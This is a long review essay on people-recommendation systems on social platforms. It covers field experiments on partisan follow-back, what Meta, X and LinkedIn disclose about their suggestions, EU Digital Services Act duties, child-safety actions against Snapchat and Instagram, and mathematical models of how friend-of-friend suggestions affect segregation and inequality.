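Suggestions change a network only if people accept them. In *Make New Friends, but Keep the Old* (2009), Chen, Geyer and colleagues at IBM compared several methods on the company's internal social network. One method matched employees by the content they had written, another suggested friends of friends, and others combined signals. The team surveyed 500 users about personalized suggestions and ran a field study with 3,000. All the methods expanded people's friend lists. Employees responded better to suggestions based on social links, but these more often named people they already knew, while matching by content was better at finding strangers they were glad to meet. A high acceptance rate may therefore partly measure how many existing acquaintances a service has found, rather than how many new people it has introduced.

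The IBM suggestions came from colleagues' real profiles, which mixed interests, job and location. To isolate politics, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, created eight human-looking accounts whose descriptions differed only in party and strength of support, with half favouring the Democrats and half the Republicans. They sorted Twitter users by the political leaning of the news sites they shared, had a randomly assigned account follow each user, and checked who followed back.

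Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party, a difference of 9.3 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans showed the preference equally, and on average it made no difference whether the account's support for its party was strong or mild. After two days, Twitter stopped the accounts from following more people, which left 842 users instead of the planned 6,000. All of them had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, so they were probably more political than most users. But they were responding to strangers, so existing friendships and the platform's suggestions cannot account for the preference.

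Ajzenman and colleagues compared how shared politics and a shared interest in a football club affect whether users follow an account back. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, they created fictitious accounts that supported one of the two main candidates (Lula or Bolsonaro), a football club, or both. The accounts followed 4,620 politically active users in 43 rounds, and after five days the researchers recorded who had followed back and who had blocked them. When an account showed only a club, supporting the same club as the user raised the follow-back rate by 13.4 percentage points, or 58.5%. When it showed only a candidate, supporting the same candidate as the user raised the rate by 20 points, or 119%.

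Those figures imply that roughly 36% or 37% of users followed back an account that shared their club or their candidate. About 23% followed back a supporter of another club, but only about 17% followed back a supporter of the other candidate. Hostility toward supporters of the other candidate is clearer in the blocking results. Sharing a candidate reduced blocking by 12.3 points, while sharing a club reduced it by 1.4.

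A shared football club also mattered less when the account's politics were known. It added 13.4 points when they were unknown, 8.5 when the two agreed about politics, and 4.3 when they disagreed. A recommender that matches people by a harmless interest may therefore suggest political opponents to each other, but they may accept few of those suggestions if their profiles reveal their politics.

A shared contact has a smaller effect than a shared party. In the experiment described in *The invisible handshake*, a shared contact raised the follow-back rate by 35%. *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, the academic paper on that experiment, reports that the effect was larger when the user had interacted more with the shared contact. A shared contact is also less noticeable than a shared party, because it appears as a single name on a profile, whereas the political accounts showed their loyalties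 in their descriptions. The percentages for party and contact come from different users at different times, so their ratio is only a rough guide.

Some triangles on Twitter close without users seeing a mutual contact or receiving a follow suggestion. Smith, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent structures of attention on social media are driven by amplification*, found that amplifying another account's posts causes more triangles to close. The person in the middle introduces one account to the other by passing on its posts.

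In all these field experiments on Twitter and X, a stranger followed the user first, and the user decided whether to follow back. Choosing from a list of suggestions is different because nobody is waiting for a response. Even so, a ranking model trained on accepted suggestions will learn any preference users show for their own political side. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that a platform that wants to reduce political sorting may have to actively counter that preference, because removing political bias from the algorithm would leave the users' own preference in place.

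## What platforms disclose about their suggestions

Outsiders have few ways to find out whether a platform counters or reinforces its users' preference for their own political side. They rely mainly on what the companies publish: help pages, short technical summaries that Meta calls system cards, some released code, and reports that European law requires from the largest platforms. Most of this material describes which facts the platforms use to make suggestions, but very little of it shows how much each fact matters.

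### Facebook and Instagram

Meta last updated its card on Facebook's People You May Know on 13 December 2024, and the same version was still online in March 2026. The system gathers candidates such as friends of the user's friends and members of groups the user has joined. It then ranks them by how likely the user is to engage with each one, and removes profiles that may break Facebook's rules.

Meta predicts separately whether the user will send a request and whether the other person will accept it. It lists versions of both predictions for people who have more than 60 friends or visit daily, for people who have fewer friends and visit less often, and for people in the United States. A seventh prediction estimates whether the user will send a request and then send more from the same row of suggestions. Someone may therefore rank highly partly because suggesting them tends to lead to more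 requests.

The card does not explain how Meta combines these predictions. Multiplying the first two would give the chance that a suggestion leads to a friendship. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a user would send a request to an old classmate and a 30% chance that the classmate would accept it, which gives a 6% chance of a friendship. A colleague whom the user has only a 10% chance of asking, but who accepts 80% of requests, would rank higher, at 8%. Under such a rule, how readily people accept requests could outweigh how much the user wants to know them.

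Meta lists five signals for each of the seven predictions, or 35 entries with some repeats. Most measure activity and responsiveness, such as how many requests a person has pending, what share of past requests they accepted, how long ago they last used Facebook, and how often people open their profile when Facebook suggests them. None concern interests or opinions. The only one about mutual friends is the ratio of mutual friends to the two people's total number of friends, which Meta lists for predicting whether a user in the United States will send a request.

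That ratio is the Jaccard index if the total counts each friend once, but Meta doesn't define "total". If the total is the sum of the two friend counts, Ana's candidate E in the earlier example scores 0.33 instead of 0.50, and F still scores 0.03. Either way, the ratio disadvantages candidates with many friends, though other signals on the list, such as the number of past requests a person has accepted, may favour them.

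Meta's list also includes whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details, so a user who has never shared an address book can still receive suggestions because someone else shared theirs. Users can dismiss individual people or hide the whole feature to see it less often, but Meta lists no control that removes it entirely. If users limit friend requests to friends of friends, Facebook suggests them only to that group.

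Shared interests play a clearer part in Instagram's Suggested Accounts, according to Meta's card, which dates from 7 March 2025 and had not changed by August 2026. The candidates include people who follow the same accounts as the user, popular accounts in the user's region, and accounts related to topics and products the user has recently engaged with.

All five of Instagram's listed predictions concern following an account, and most also cover what happens afterwards, such as whether the account follows back or the user later visits its profile. The most common signal, which Meta lists for four of the five predictions, is how long the suggested account has already followed the user. People are likely to follow back an account that already follows them, so this signal can produce a good suggestion even when the two people share no contacts or interests. Meta lists the number of mutual friends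 for two predictions.

Instagram users can stop the app from syncing their contacts, and they can unlink their Facebook account so that Facebook data no longer affects the suggestions. They can also open a non-personalised list of accounts.

### X

X publishes a detailed page on its account recommendations, which is undated but was online in July 2024. Its table of 30 signals shows whether each one describes the user, the candidate account or both, and at which step the system uses it. Nine of the signals help to gather candidates: language, location, phone and email address books, likes, reposts, mentions, profile views and clicks on posts. X then samples from each source of candidates according to its past performance, mixes the samples, filters the result, and ranks the remaining accounts by how likely the user is to follow them and engage with them positively.

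The table lists follows only as a ranking signal, which is surprising because Twitter's earlier systems started from follows. X may have changed its method, or the table may be incomplete. One outside result fits the table better than it fits the older accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to reproduce X's suggestions by counting shared contacts and did worse than guessing.

The table's "interests" are the topics the user has chosen to follow. X uses them only when ranking candidates, and it does not list the candidate's topics alongside them. X could still compare what the two people like and repost, since those signals cover both of them.

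On a shorter help page, online in May 2024, X discloses two practices that are not in the table. If a user's settings allow it, X may base suggestions on the user's visits to other websites that integrate X content. It may also include promoted accounts, so some suggestions may be advertisements.

X may suggest accounts to a user because the user uploaded an address book containing someone's number, or because someone else uploaded one containing the user's. Users can stop X from suggesting their account to people who have their number or email address, and they can delete contacts they uploaded earlier. But X warns that similar suggestions may continue, because it can also base them on the accounts a user already follows. Users in the European Union can choose suggestions that are not personalised.

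### LinkedIn

According to LinkedIn's help page, People You May Know bases its suggestions on what two members have in common, such as shared connections, an employer or a school, and on the contacts that members import from their address books. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to submit an independently audited description of how they profile consumers, and LinkedIn's is much longer than its help page.

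Deloitte's *Independent Accountant's Report* on that description covers LinkedIn's practice as of 6 January 2024. In the description, LinkedIn tells regulators that it uses members' interests, goals, career status, skills and activity to show them relevant jobs, people, organisations and groups. It infers some of these facts, and may conclude from a member's profile or connections that the member has a skill they never listed. Because LinkedIn can treat connections as evidence of skills, shared connections and shared interests are less clearly separated in its data than in academic models.

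LinkedIn said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that People You May Know "primarily uses data like the Economic Graph and platform interactions". The Economic Graph is LinkedIn's map of members, companies, jobs, skills and schools. The article is about a change LinkedIn made to stop certain kinds of user from dominating the suggestions, so that where members grew up, studied or worked would not limit their networks. Such announcements are unusual because they address who benefits from suggestions, whereas the help pages mostly describe the data used to make them.

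### Do platforms name shared connections and common interests?

Dantas Franco and colleagues justify building their model around two signals partly by pointing to these disclosures. They write that large platforms commonly name shared connections and common interests as key metrics in the information they publish, and cite the pages on Facebook's People You May Know, X's account recommendations and LinkedIn's People You May Know. The table compares Facebook and X with Instagram, the other service whose page lists individual signals.

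| Signal | Facebook (December 2024) | Instagram (March 2025) | X (online in July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual connections | Friends of friends; ratio of mutual friends to all friends | People who follow the same accounts; number of mutual friends | Follows of both people, with no count of shared ones |
| Interests | Shared groups only | Topics and products recently engaged with | Topics the user follows; likes, reposts and clicks |
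| Contact uploads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location | Separate predictions for the United States | Popular accounts in the user's region | Country and approximate location |
| Popularity | Friend counts; requests accepted and pending | Number of followers; number of popular followers | Not listed |
| Opinions | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn all name shared connections as a basis for their suggestions, but the evidence for X is less clear. The disclosures also support common interests as a basis on Instagram and LinkedIn, and on X if likes and reposts count as interests. Facebook's only sign of a shared interest is membership of the same group, which is weak evidence because people join groups for schools, streets and workplaces as well as hobbies.

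The model differs from what platforms disclose in two ways. First, Dantas Franco and colleagues treat common interests as the platforms' counterpart of opinion similarity, but no platform in the table lists opinions, and interests track political views closely on some services and loosely on others. Second, much of what the platforms list is neither kind of similarity. A person's habit of accepting requests, their recent activity and whether they already follow the user all affect the ranking on Facebook or Instagram. A model with only two signals leaves out much of what decides a real suggestion. It can still be useful for comparing those signals, but its results describe a simplified recommender, not any particular company's product.

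The lack of any mention of opinions in these disclosures proves little about what the systems do. Meta states in its general introduction to the cards that they describe some of the key models and signals, and that both change frequently. A card that has not changed for more than a year is therefore probably out of date. Deloitte similarly states that its audit checked the description LinkedIn provided, but did not assess whether LinkedIn uses profiling techniques that its management had not identified.

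Even a complete list of signals might not show whether a system sorts people by politics. X's table would look the same whether or not its system has the left–right separation that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in their reconstruction.

### What released code adds

Twitter published much of its recommendation code in 2023, including the service behind "Who to Follow". According to the documentation that came with it, the ranking score is a weighted sum of two probabilities:

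score = a × P(user follows, if X shows the suggestion) + b × P(user engages positively, if they follow)

The help page mentions both predictions but not the sum. The documentation also describes a late step that adds a line to a suggestion, such as "followed by" and a name. A shared contact can therefore influence both whether the system makes a suggestion and whether the user accepts it.

The documentation does not give the weights for follows (a) and engagement (b), which can decide the order of suggestions. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of following account A and, after following it, a 20% chance of engaging with its posts. For account B, the chances are 3% and 60%. A ranks above B only if a is more than 20 times b. Twitter also withheld the trained models and the data behind them, so nobody outside the company could run the service to see whom it suggests.

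X released new code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Elon Musk's promise to open all the code that determines which posts X recommends to users, and to repeat the release every four weeks. X (2026), in documentation updated on 15 May 2026, describes the repository as the system behind the "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere. The repository's history showed three sets of changes by then, fewer than a four-week schedule would have produced.

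The new feed uses a model derived from Grok, the AI model of Musk's company xAI. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, it predicts a user's reactions from past behaviour, including likes, replies, profile visits, blocks and mutes. This helps explain how X chooses posts by strangers, through which people may find accounts to follow. The 2023 code is more than three years old, but it is still more informative about how X suggests accounts.

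### The law behind the pages

Much of this disclosure responds to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Vicinanza's *User Autonomy and Algorithmic Recommendations under the Digital Services Act* distinguishes transparency duties, the right to an option that does not rely on profiling, and the assessment of systemic risks.

Article 27 requires a platform to set out in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender systems and any options for changing them. It must include the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The lists of signals in the cards and the X table go some way towards meeting the first requirement but do much less to meet the second, because neither Meta nor X ranks its signals by importance or explains why one matters more than another.

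Article 38 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Deloitte's report defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, in particular to analyse or predict something about them.

Counting shared friends to predict whom someone knows appears to meet that definition, as does comparing two people's tastes. Without either method, a platform can offer little except the same popular accounts to everybody. Such a list may suit one-way follows on Instagram or X, but VK's tests suggest that popularity is almost useless for suggesting friends. Meta's non-personalised alternative to People You May Know is the search box in Facebook's Feeds tab, where users look for people themselves.

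Political opinions have a special status under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation has the consent rule that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti invoke, and also makes other exceptions, for example for information that a person has manifestly made public. It is less clear whether the rule covers a recommender that learns users' politics as a by-product. In 2023, in a case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule can apply whether or not the company intends to obtain sensitive information, which strengthens Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's argument about unintended breaches. But a platform could argue that a user who publicly follows a party's politicians has made their views public.

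The Digital Services Act is stricter about advertising. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, explains that Article 26 bars platforms from using sensitive data, such as political views, to build profiles for displaying advertisements. The act has no matching ban on using a person's inferred party loyalty to choose which people to suggest to them, although the data protection rule still applies.

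### Risk reports and audits

The largest platforms must also assess each year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate and children, and reduce the risks they find. These assessments must consider the design of their recommender systems, and independent auditors check compliance. A platform would be expected to use the resulting reports to discuss whether its suggestions divide people.

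Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, calls the risk reports a rare case of technology companies publicly confronting the harm their services may do to society. Most of the largest platforms released their latest round in late 2025. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, examined how that round treats public debate and elections and found no substantive change since the first.

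Public bodies publish few measurements of their own. On 1 July 2026 the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, published its second overview of the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, with attention to protecting minors. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first overview, urges it to examine the platforms' assessments critically and to draw on detailed studies by academics and civil society. An overview based mainly on company reports will have the same gaps as those reports.

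An auditor can confirm that a platform has published the parameters of its friend suggestions and offers an option without profiling, but neither finding shows whether the suggestions keep groups apart. According to KPMG's *DSA audit reports benchmark*, content moderation received the most negative opinions in the 2024/2025 audits, especially for the handling of complaints. Regulators have paid more attention to recommender systems. The articles on these systems were the second most common subject of their formal requests for information, after systemic risk assessment.

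### Suggesting children to strangers

Regulators have intervened most directly on suggested accounts to protect children from adults. Recommending people by shared connections poses a particular danger. An adult who persuades one pupil in a class to accept a friend request becomes a friend of a friend to the rest of the class, and a system that recommends friends of friends may then suggest that adult to all of them. Each further acceptance gives the adult more shared contacts, which makes the next suggestion more likely and may also reassure the children.

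In spring 2025, at its antitrust trial against Meta, the US Federal Trade Commission presented an internal Meta document from 2019 about inappropriate interactions with children on Instagram. Bloomberg reported that minors made up 27% of the accounts Instagram had suggested to suspected groomers, compared with 7% of those it suggested to adults in general. A system that learns from users' past follows would probably produce such a gap, because it suggests more of the kinds of accounts they have sought out. The figures predate protections such as Instagram's restricted accounts for teenagers, so they don't measure the present risk. They do show that Meta could measure which accounts its system suggested to which users, but its public card on Instagram's suggestions contains no such figures.

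Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) argues for reading Meta's and TikTok's EU risk assessments alongside the evidence that US courts have forced companies to make public, especially on the health of minors. That evidence includes internal documents that staff wrote for colleagues who needed to know how large a problem was, while the companies write the assessments for publication.

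The clearest case on suggested contacts concerns Snapchat. Its owner, Snap, says in a submission to the British regulator Ofcom that it designed the service to connect people to real friends instead of strangers. Two users can exchange messages only after a mutual friend request, and friend lists are private. But on 26 March 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against the service under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission investigates Snapchat's compliance with child protection rules*, 2026).

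In its full press release, which EU Reporter reprinted, the Commission says it opened proceedings partly because Snapchat's "Find Friends" system automatically recommends children and teenagers to other users. It assessed Snapchat against its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, under which platforms should not suggest adults to minors as contacts and adults should not be able to find minors easily. These are suspicions, and opening proceedings does not establish a breach. The investigation also covers age checks, reporting tools and the sale of drugs and vapes.

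Britain obtained a change sooner, in May 2026, when Snap committed to default settings that prevent unknown adults from contacting children and no longer encourage children to add strangers, according to Ofcom's *Tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children*. These protections apply only to children in the United Kingdom (Ofcom, 2026). Meta agreed to develop a setting that hides teenagers' connection lists on Instagram by default, which would make it harder for a stranger to find a child's friends through that child's account.

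On 6 November, Ofcom announced that Snapchat had begun to disable "Find Friends" by default for British children. *Snapchat starts disabling friend-finder feature for UK children* (Ammon News, 2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes an Ofcom director who called the change "long overdue". The new default works only if Snapchat can tell which users are children. Ofcom had found in May that 32% of British children aged 8 to 12 used Snapchat, despite its minimum age of 13, and Snapchat promised effective age checks only by the end of the year.

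The Commission's other large cases of 2026 were mostly about different features. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported on one in July, and its *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported in November on another about TikTok's feed of posts. In late July the Commission also accused TikTok of failing to meet safety standards for minors, and MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists predatory behaviour among the risks the Commission cited. None of these three cases was about whether suggested accounts divide users by opinion.

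### What outsiders cannot check

Platforms publish at most a formula for weighting the factors behind their suggestions, and Facebook and Instagram do not publish even that. Without the weights themselves, a reader cannot tell whether mutual friends determine most suggestions or only break ties between people the system has already chosen for their activity. A company could also make large changes, such as doubling the weight of shared interests, without editing the list of factors on its page.

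Test results would settle some of these questions. Platforms regularly run experiments on their recommenders, and they can remove one signal for a random group of users and record what changes. VK and Snapchat have published results of this type, but mainly to report how many more friendships a new model produced. LinkedIn's experiment on job-finding also tracked whether the new contacts helped people find jobs. A similar test could record how many suggestions cross a political or social divide, and what share of those suggestions users accept. The system cards and help pages contain no such results.

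Effects on the whole network are the hardest to disclose, because a company would have to measure them first. Ordinary tests compare users who see the new ranking with users who see the old one. They can miss wider effects because a friendship may join people in different test groups, and its effects spread to friends outside the test. The total number of links between communities can also change over several years, while tests such as VK's last two weeks.

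Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The data could include suggestions that users saw and declined. Most work on friend suggestions so far has lacked such data and relied instead on mathematical models, traces that suggestions leave in public networks, and volunteers who agree to have their screens recorded.

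## What suggestions do to networks of fixed groups

The simplest mathematical models put everyone in a group that never changes, such as a gender, an ethnicity or a lifelong party affiliation, and let only the links between people change. Unlike in models where opinions also shift, it is enough to ask whether suggestions raise or lower the share of links between groups. Published models of friend-of-friend suggestions produce opposite results, mainly because they differ in one assumption about how people choose.

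### Friends of friends are more mixed than friends

Closing triangles, or linking people who share a friend, can make a network less segregated, as Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*. Many researchers have assumed the opposite, since a friend's friends tend to resemble the friend. In the paper's simplest model, any two people are friends with probability p if they are in the same group and q if they are in different groups. Homophily means that p is larger than q. The researchers pick at random a case in which two people share a friend but are not friends themselves, and link the two. They proved that in a large network with homophily, this raises the share of links between groups, whatever the number and sizes of the groups.

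Suppose that 200 people belong to two parties of 100, with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. An average member has about 30 friends in their own party and 10 in the other, so 25% of friendships cross party lines. A two-step walk from a member to a friend's friend ends in the other party only if exactly one of the steps crosses over. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. The walk also often ends at someone who is already a friend, and this is more common within a party. Without those cases, the cross-party share of the triangles that remain open is:

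(1 − q) × 2pq / [ (1 − q) × 2pq + (1 − p) × (p² + q²) ] = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.070) = 44%

When 25% of friendships cross party lines, adding links that cross them 44% of the time raises that share. Linking strangers at random would raise it more, since 56% of the pairs who are not yet friends come from different parties. Abebe and colleagues proved that closing triangles always mixes a homophilous network less than random introductions do.

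But few people befriend strangers at random. If members chose strangers from their own party three times as readily as strangers from the other, only 30% of their new links would cross party lines. In this example, closing triangles mixes the parties more than free choice does whenever members prefer their own party by more than about 1.7 to 1.

Abebe and colleagues also studied a growing network, using a model that the economists Matthew Jackson and Brian Rogers introduced. Each newcomer makes some friends directly, N_S from their own group and N_D from the other, and then befriends N_F friends of those friends. For two groups, the share of links that cross between them settles at:

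[ N_D + (1 − α) × N_F ] / [ N_S + N_D + 2 × (1 − α) × N_F ]

Here α is the proportion of friends of friends whom newcomers meet through a friend from their own group. If a newcomer makes eight friends directly, six of them from their own group, the share of friends from outside the group is 25%. If the newcomer makes only four directly, three from their own group, and meets four more through them with α at 0.75, the share is 33%. Both cases have the same number of links, so the increase comes from how people meet.

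To test the formula, Abebe and colleagues fitted the model to citations among more than 1.5 million papers, treating each paper's field as its group. The formula predicted the mixing well in five of six clusters of fields, but not in artificial intelligence. However, triangle closing accounted for only 3% to 5% of the mixing, and citing a paper is very different from accepting a friend.

### When people also choose among friends of friends

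Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks*. Their model has a fixed number of people and links. At each step, it picks a person and proposes a candidate, who is a friend of a friend with probability c and otherwise anyone in the network. The person accepts a candidate from their own group with probability s and one from the other group with probability 1 − s. After accepting, the person drops one of their old links at random.

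With two equal groups, s = 0.7 and no closing of triangles, half of all candidates come from each group, and people's preferences turn this into 70% own-group friends. Now suppose half of the candidates are friends of friends. When 70% of friends belong to a person's own group, 58% of friends of friends do too (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The own-group share of all candidates is then 54% instead of 50%. People apply the same preference to this pool, which makes 73% of new links own-group. Each later pool is slightly more one-sided, until the own-group share of new links settles at 75%.

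Abebe and colleagues reran this model with one change, making people accept friends of friends equally readily from either group.

| Two equal groups, s = 0.7 | Own-group friends | Links between groups |
|---|---|---|
| No candidates are friends of friends | 70% | 30% |
| Half are, and people prefer their own group among them | 75% | 25% |
| Half are, and people have no preference among them | 61% | 39% |

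Asikainen and colleagues agree that closing triangles without a preference for one's own group cannot maintain existing homophily. The two teams disagree about whether people who meet through a mutual friend still favour their own group. That preference could also weaken without disappearing. At s = 0.7, people accept strangers from their own group 2.3 times as readily as other strangers. If they accepted friends of friends from their own group 1.7 times as readily as other friends of friends, closing triangles would leave the network's mix unchanged. A stronger preference would make the network more segregated, and a weaker one would make it more integrated.

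The evidence on that preference is mixed. Abebe and colleagues cite work on real networks that supports equal treatment. In the Twitter experiment, users were nearly three times as likely to follow back accounts from their own party, which suggests a strong preference, but the experiment involved strangers with no mutual contact.

A recommender can introduce the bias even if its users have none. In the example of 200 people, two members of the same party who are not yet friends share about ten friends on average, while two members of different parties share about six. If a service suggested only people with at least 15 shared friends, about 98% of its suggestions would stay within a party. The theorem of Abebe and colleagues therefore applies to services that suggest a random friend of a friend, but not to those that rank candidates by number of shared contacts.

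If Asikainen and colleagues' assumption holds, people's preference for their own group is weaker than the separation in their network suggests. They fitted their model to links between liberal and conservative American blogs in 2005. If no links came from closing triangles, the observed separation would imply that bloggers accepted links to their own side with a probability of about 0.91. If every link came from closing triangles, a probability of 0.66 would be enough. The true figure depends on how many links came from closing triangles, which the data do not include.

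Frequent triangle closing can also make segregation hard to reverse. If every new link comes from closing triangles, even a moderate preference for one's own group eventually splits the network into two disconnected groups. When nine in ten candidates are friends of friends, two groups of equal size with identical preferences can end up with both linking mostly to the same one, and chance alone can decide which one. Because the state of such a network depends on its history, weakening people's preferences later may not undo the separation, so Asikainen and colleagues recommend intervening early.

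Some separation may help a minority. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) simulated when people fall silent because they feel outnumbered. In the simulation, closing triangles (linking people who share a connection) made minority members more likely to have supportive people around them, and so to speak up. But it did the same for the majority, and together with a preference for one's own group, it sped up segregation.

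### Less segregation but less equal numbers of friends

Suggestions can concentrate links on a few people as well as segregate a network. Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) simulated both outcomes together in *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*. Preferential attachment is a tendency to link to people who already have many links. The simulated networks grow to 5,000 people, 20% of them in a minority, and each newcomer makes three links. The first can go to anyone, and each of the others goes to a friend of a friend with a probability that the researchers varied.

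When newcomers chose at random among friends of friends, closing more triangles reduced segregation, as Abebe and colleagues had found. But when newcomers applied their usual preference for their own group, closing triangles left segregation unchanged and did not amplify it as Asikainen and colleagues describe. Bachmann and colleagues ruled out preferential attachment as the reason. Part of the reason may be that links in their model are permanent, whereas people in Asikainen and colleagues' model keep replacing theirs.

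They measured inequality of connections with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same number of links and approaches 1 when one person is at the centre of all of them. Closing triangles increased inequality in most settings because it favours people who already have many links, as Su and colleagues proved for friend-of-friend suggestions. The main exception was when newcomers already preferred popular strangers and then chose at random among friends of friends. This random choice favours popular people less than the direct preference does, so closing triangles reduced inequality.

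They also calculated how often a random minority member has more links than a random majority member. When both groups moderately prefer their own members, majority members tend to have more links. When both prefer the other group, minority members tend to have more, because the many majority members seek out the few minority members. In both cases, a few people get most of the advantage, and links are distributed more unequally within the better-connected group.

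The team then compared its model with gender patterns in five decades of physics and computer science publications. In every dataset and decade, the model fitted best when scientists favoured popular people and their own gender among friends of friends as well as among strangers. This supports Asikainen and colleagues' assumption over Abebe and colleagues', but the comparison tested only full preference or none, and a collaboration network links everyone who wrote a paper together, which creates triangles even when nobody met through a mutual contact.

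For networks like these, Bachmann and colleagues expect that a friend-of-friend recommender that favors users' own group would slightly narrow the gap in connections between the groups and widen the gaps within them. A recommender that ignored popularity and group could narrow both kinds of gap.

### Which group becomes more visible

A recommender also affects how often people see members of each group. Stoica, Riederer and Chaintreau described an "algorithmic glass ceiling" in a 2018 paper of that name. According to a summary of the work by Zhang and colleagues, friend-of-friend suggestions add more exposure for the group that more strongly prefers its own members. Each new link within such a group creates more friend-of-friend paths to its other members, so they appear in more suggestions.

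Suggestions can benefit a minority group. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated many rounds of suggestions and acceptances. If the minority's members preferred connecting with each other strongly enough, the group received a disproportionately large share of exposure from every recommender tested. The strength of that preference determined how fast the advantage grew, and the minority's relative size determined how large the advantage became. In both groups, the people who were already popular gained most, however strongly the group preferred its own members.

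In *Link recommendations* (2022), Ferrara and colleagues repeatedly applied five recommendation algorithms to artificial networks with a majority and a minority group. All but node2vec tended to suggest accounts that already had many followers. The algorithms could reduce the minority's visibility, especially when each group preferred to link to the other.

This may be because friend-of-friend suggestions show majority members fewer minority members than they would choose for themselves. If 70% of each group's friends belong to the other group, a majority member's friend of a friend belongs to the minority only 42% of the time (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3).

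The effect also depends on the type of recommender. Zhang and colleagues simulated a network in which the minority made up 40% of members and preferred its own group, while the majority mostly linked to the minority. Suggestions based on similar traits favoured the minority, as in Fabbri and colleagues' work, but random friend-of-friend suggestions raised the majority's visibility more. Many of the minority members within two steps of a majority user were already that user's friends, so the remaining candidates came disproportionately from the majority.

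| Setting | Source of new links | Who gains or leads | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority strongly prefers its own group | All recommenders tested | Minority gains exposure | Fabbri and colleagues |
| Minority of 40% prefers its own group; majority links mostly to the minority | Suggestions of similar people | Minority gains visibility | Zhang and colleagues |
| The same network | Random friend-of-friend suggestions | Majority gains more visibility | Zhang and colleagues |
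| Both groups prefer the other | Five algorithms | Minority can lose visibility | *Link recommendations* |
| Minority of 20%; both groups moderately prefer their own | Strangers and friends of friends, with no recommender | Majority has more links | Bachmann and colleagues |

The first and last rows are compatible because Fabbri and colleagues measured how suggestions change exposure, while Bachmann and colleagues counted all the links people end up with. Members of a minority who mostly befriend each other can gain from suggestions and still have fewer friends overall, because they have fewer people to choose from.

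### What a suggested link sets off

Most of these simulations leave out what people do without the recommender. Zhang and colleagues added this behavior by extending the Jackson–Rogers model. Their network starts with 100 people in two equal groups, and five newcomers join at each step. Newcomers link to some strangers and then to those strangers' friends. While suggestions are on, everyone also receives them and accepts half.

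A suggested link leads to others. Suppose a service introduces Ana to Ben, and a newcomer, Finn, later befriends Ben and meets Ana through him. Finn's link to Ana did not come from a suggestion, but it would not exist without one. To measure such indirect effects, Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation again, this time preventing newcomers from meeting anyone through a suggested link:

total effect = outcome with suggestions − outcome without suggestions

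direct effect = outcome with suggestions but no meetings through suggested links − outcome without suggestions

indirect effect = total effect − direct effect

They tested one recommender that picked a friend of a friend at random and another that favoured people with similar traits. The similarity recommender raised homophily, while the friend-of-friend recommender lowered it. About a third of ordinary friend-of-friend links crossed between the groups. The share was lower for links formed through similarity suggestions and higher for those formed through friend-of-friend suggestions.

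The longer suggestions had run, the larger the share of newcomers' friend-of-friend links that depended on them, and this share stayed constant after suggestions stopped. Homophily drifted back towards the level it would have had without suggestions, but more slowly than when the simulation blocked these indirect links.

Friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of connections per person more equal. When the suggestions stopped, inequality rose well above the level in the network that never had them, because the gap between older and newer members grew. For example, suppose 100 members have five friends each, and suggestions raise everyone to 20. The Gini coefficient is 0 before and after. If suggestions then stop and 100 newcomers join with five friends each, the older half of the network has 80% of the connections and the coefficient is 0.3. The effect shrank when people dropped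 an old connection for each new one they accepted.

In *Engineering Social Networks*, Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues (2026) studied students whom a university had randomly assigned to rooms and small social groups. The social groups changed friendships almost entirely by leading more students who shared a friend to become friends themselves, so estimates that ignored this effect could mislead. Room assignments differ from online suggestions, but in both cases an institution introduces people, who then form further connections themselves.

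How long such effects last depends on the model. Abebe and colleagues calculated what happens if a platform briefly gives newcomers a more mixed set of first friends. In their growing network with α = 0.75, where half of all links go to friends of friends, 18% of the initial effect remains when the network is ten times as old. Without triangle closing, 10% would remain. New arrivals dilute the change in both cases. But in Asikainen and colleagues' model, nobody joins or leaves, and a network with a lot of triangle closing can stay in the state an early change pushed it into.

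Delayed and indirect effects also distort the results of the methods companies and researchers use to evaluate suggestions. Zhang and colleagues simulated an ordinary experiment in which only some users receive suggestions. Even after they corrected for links between users who received suggestions and users who didn't, the experiment overestimated how much the similarity recommender raised homophily and underestimated how much the friend-of-friend recommender lowered it. In most settings, the estimates got worse the longer the experiment ran.

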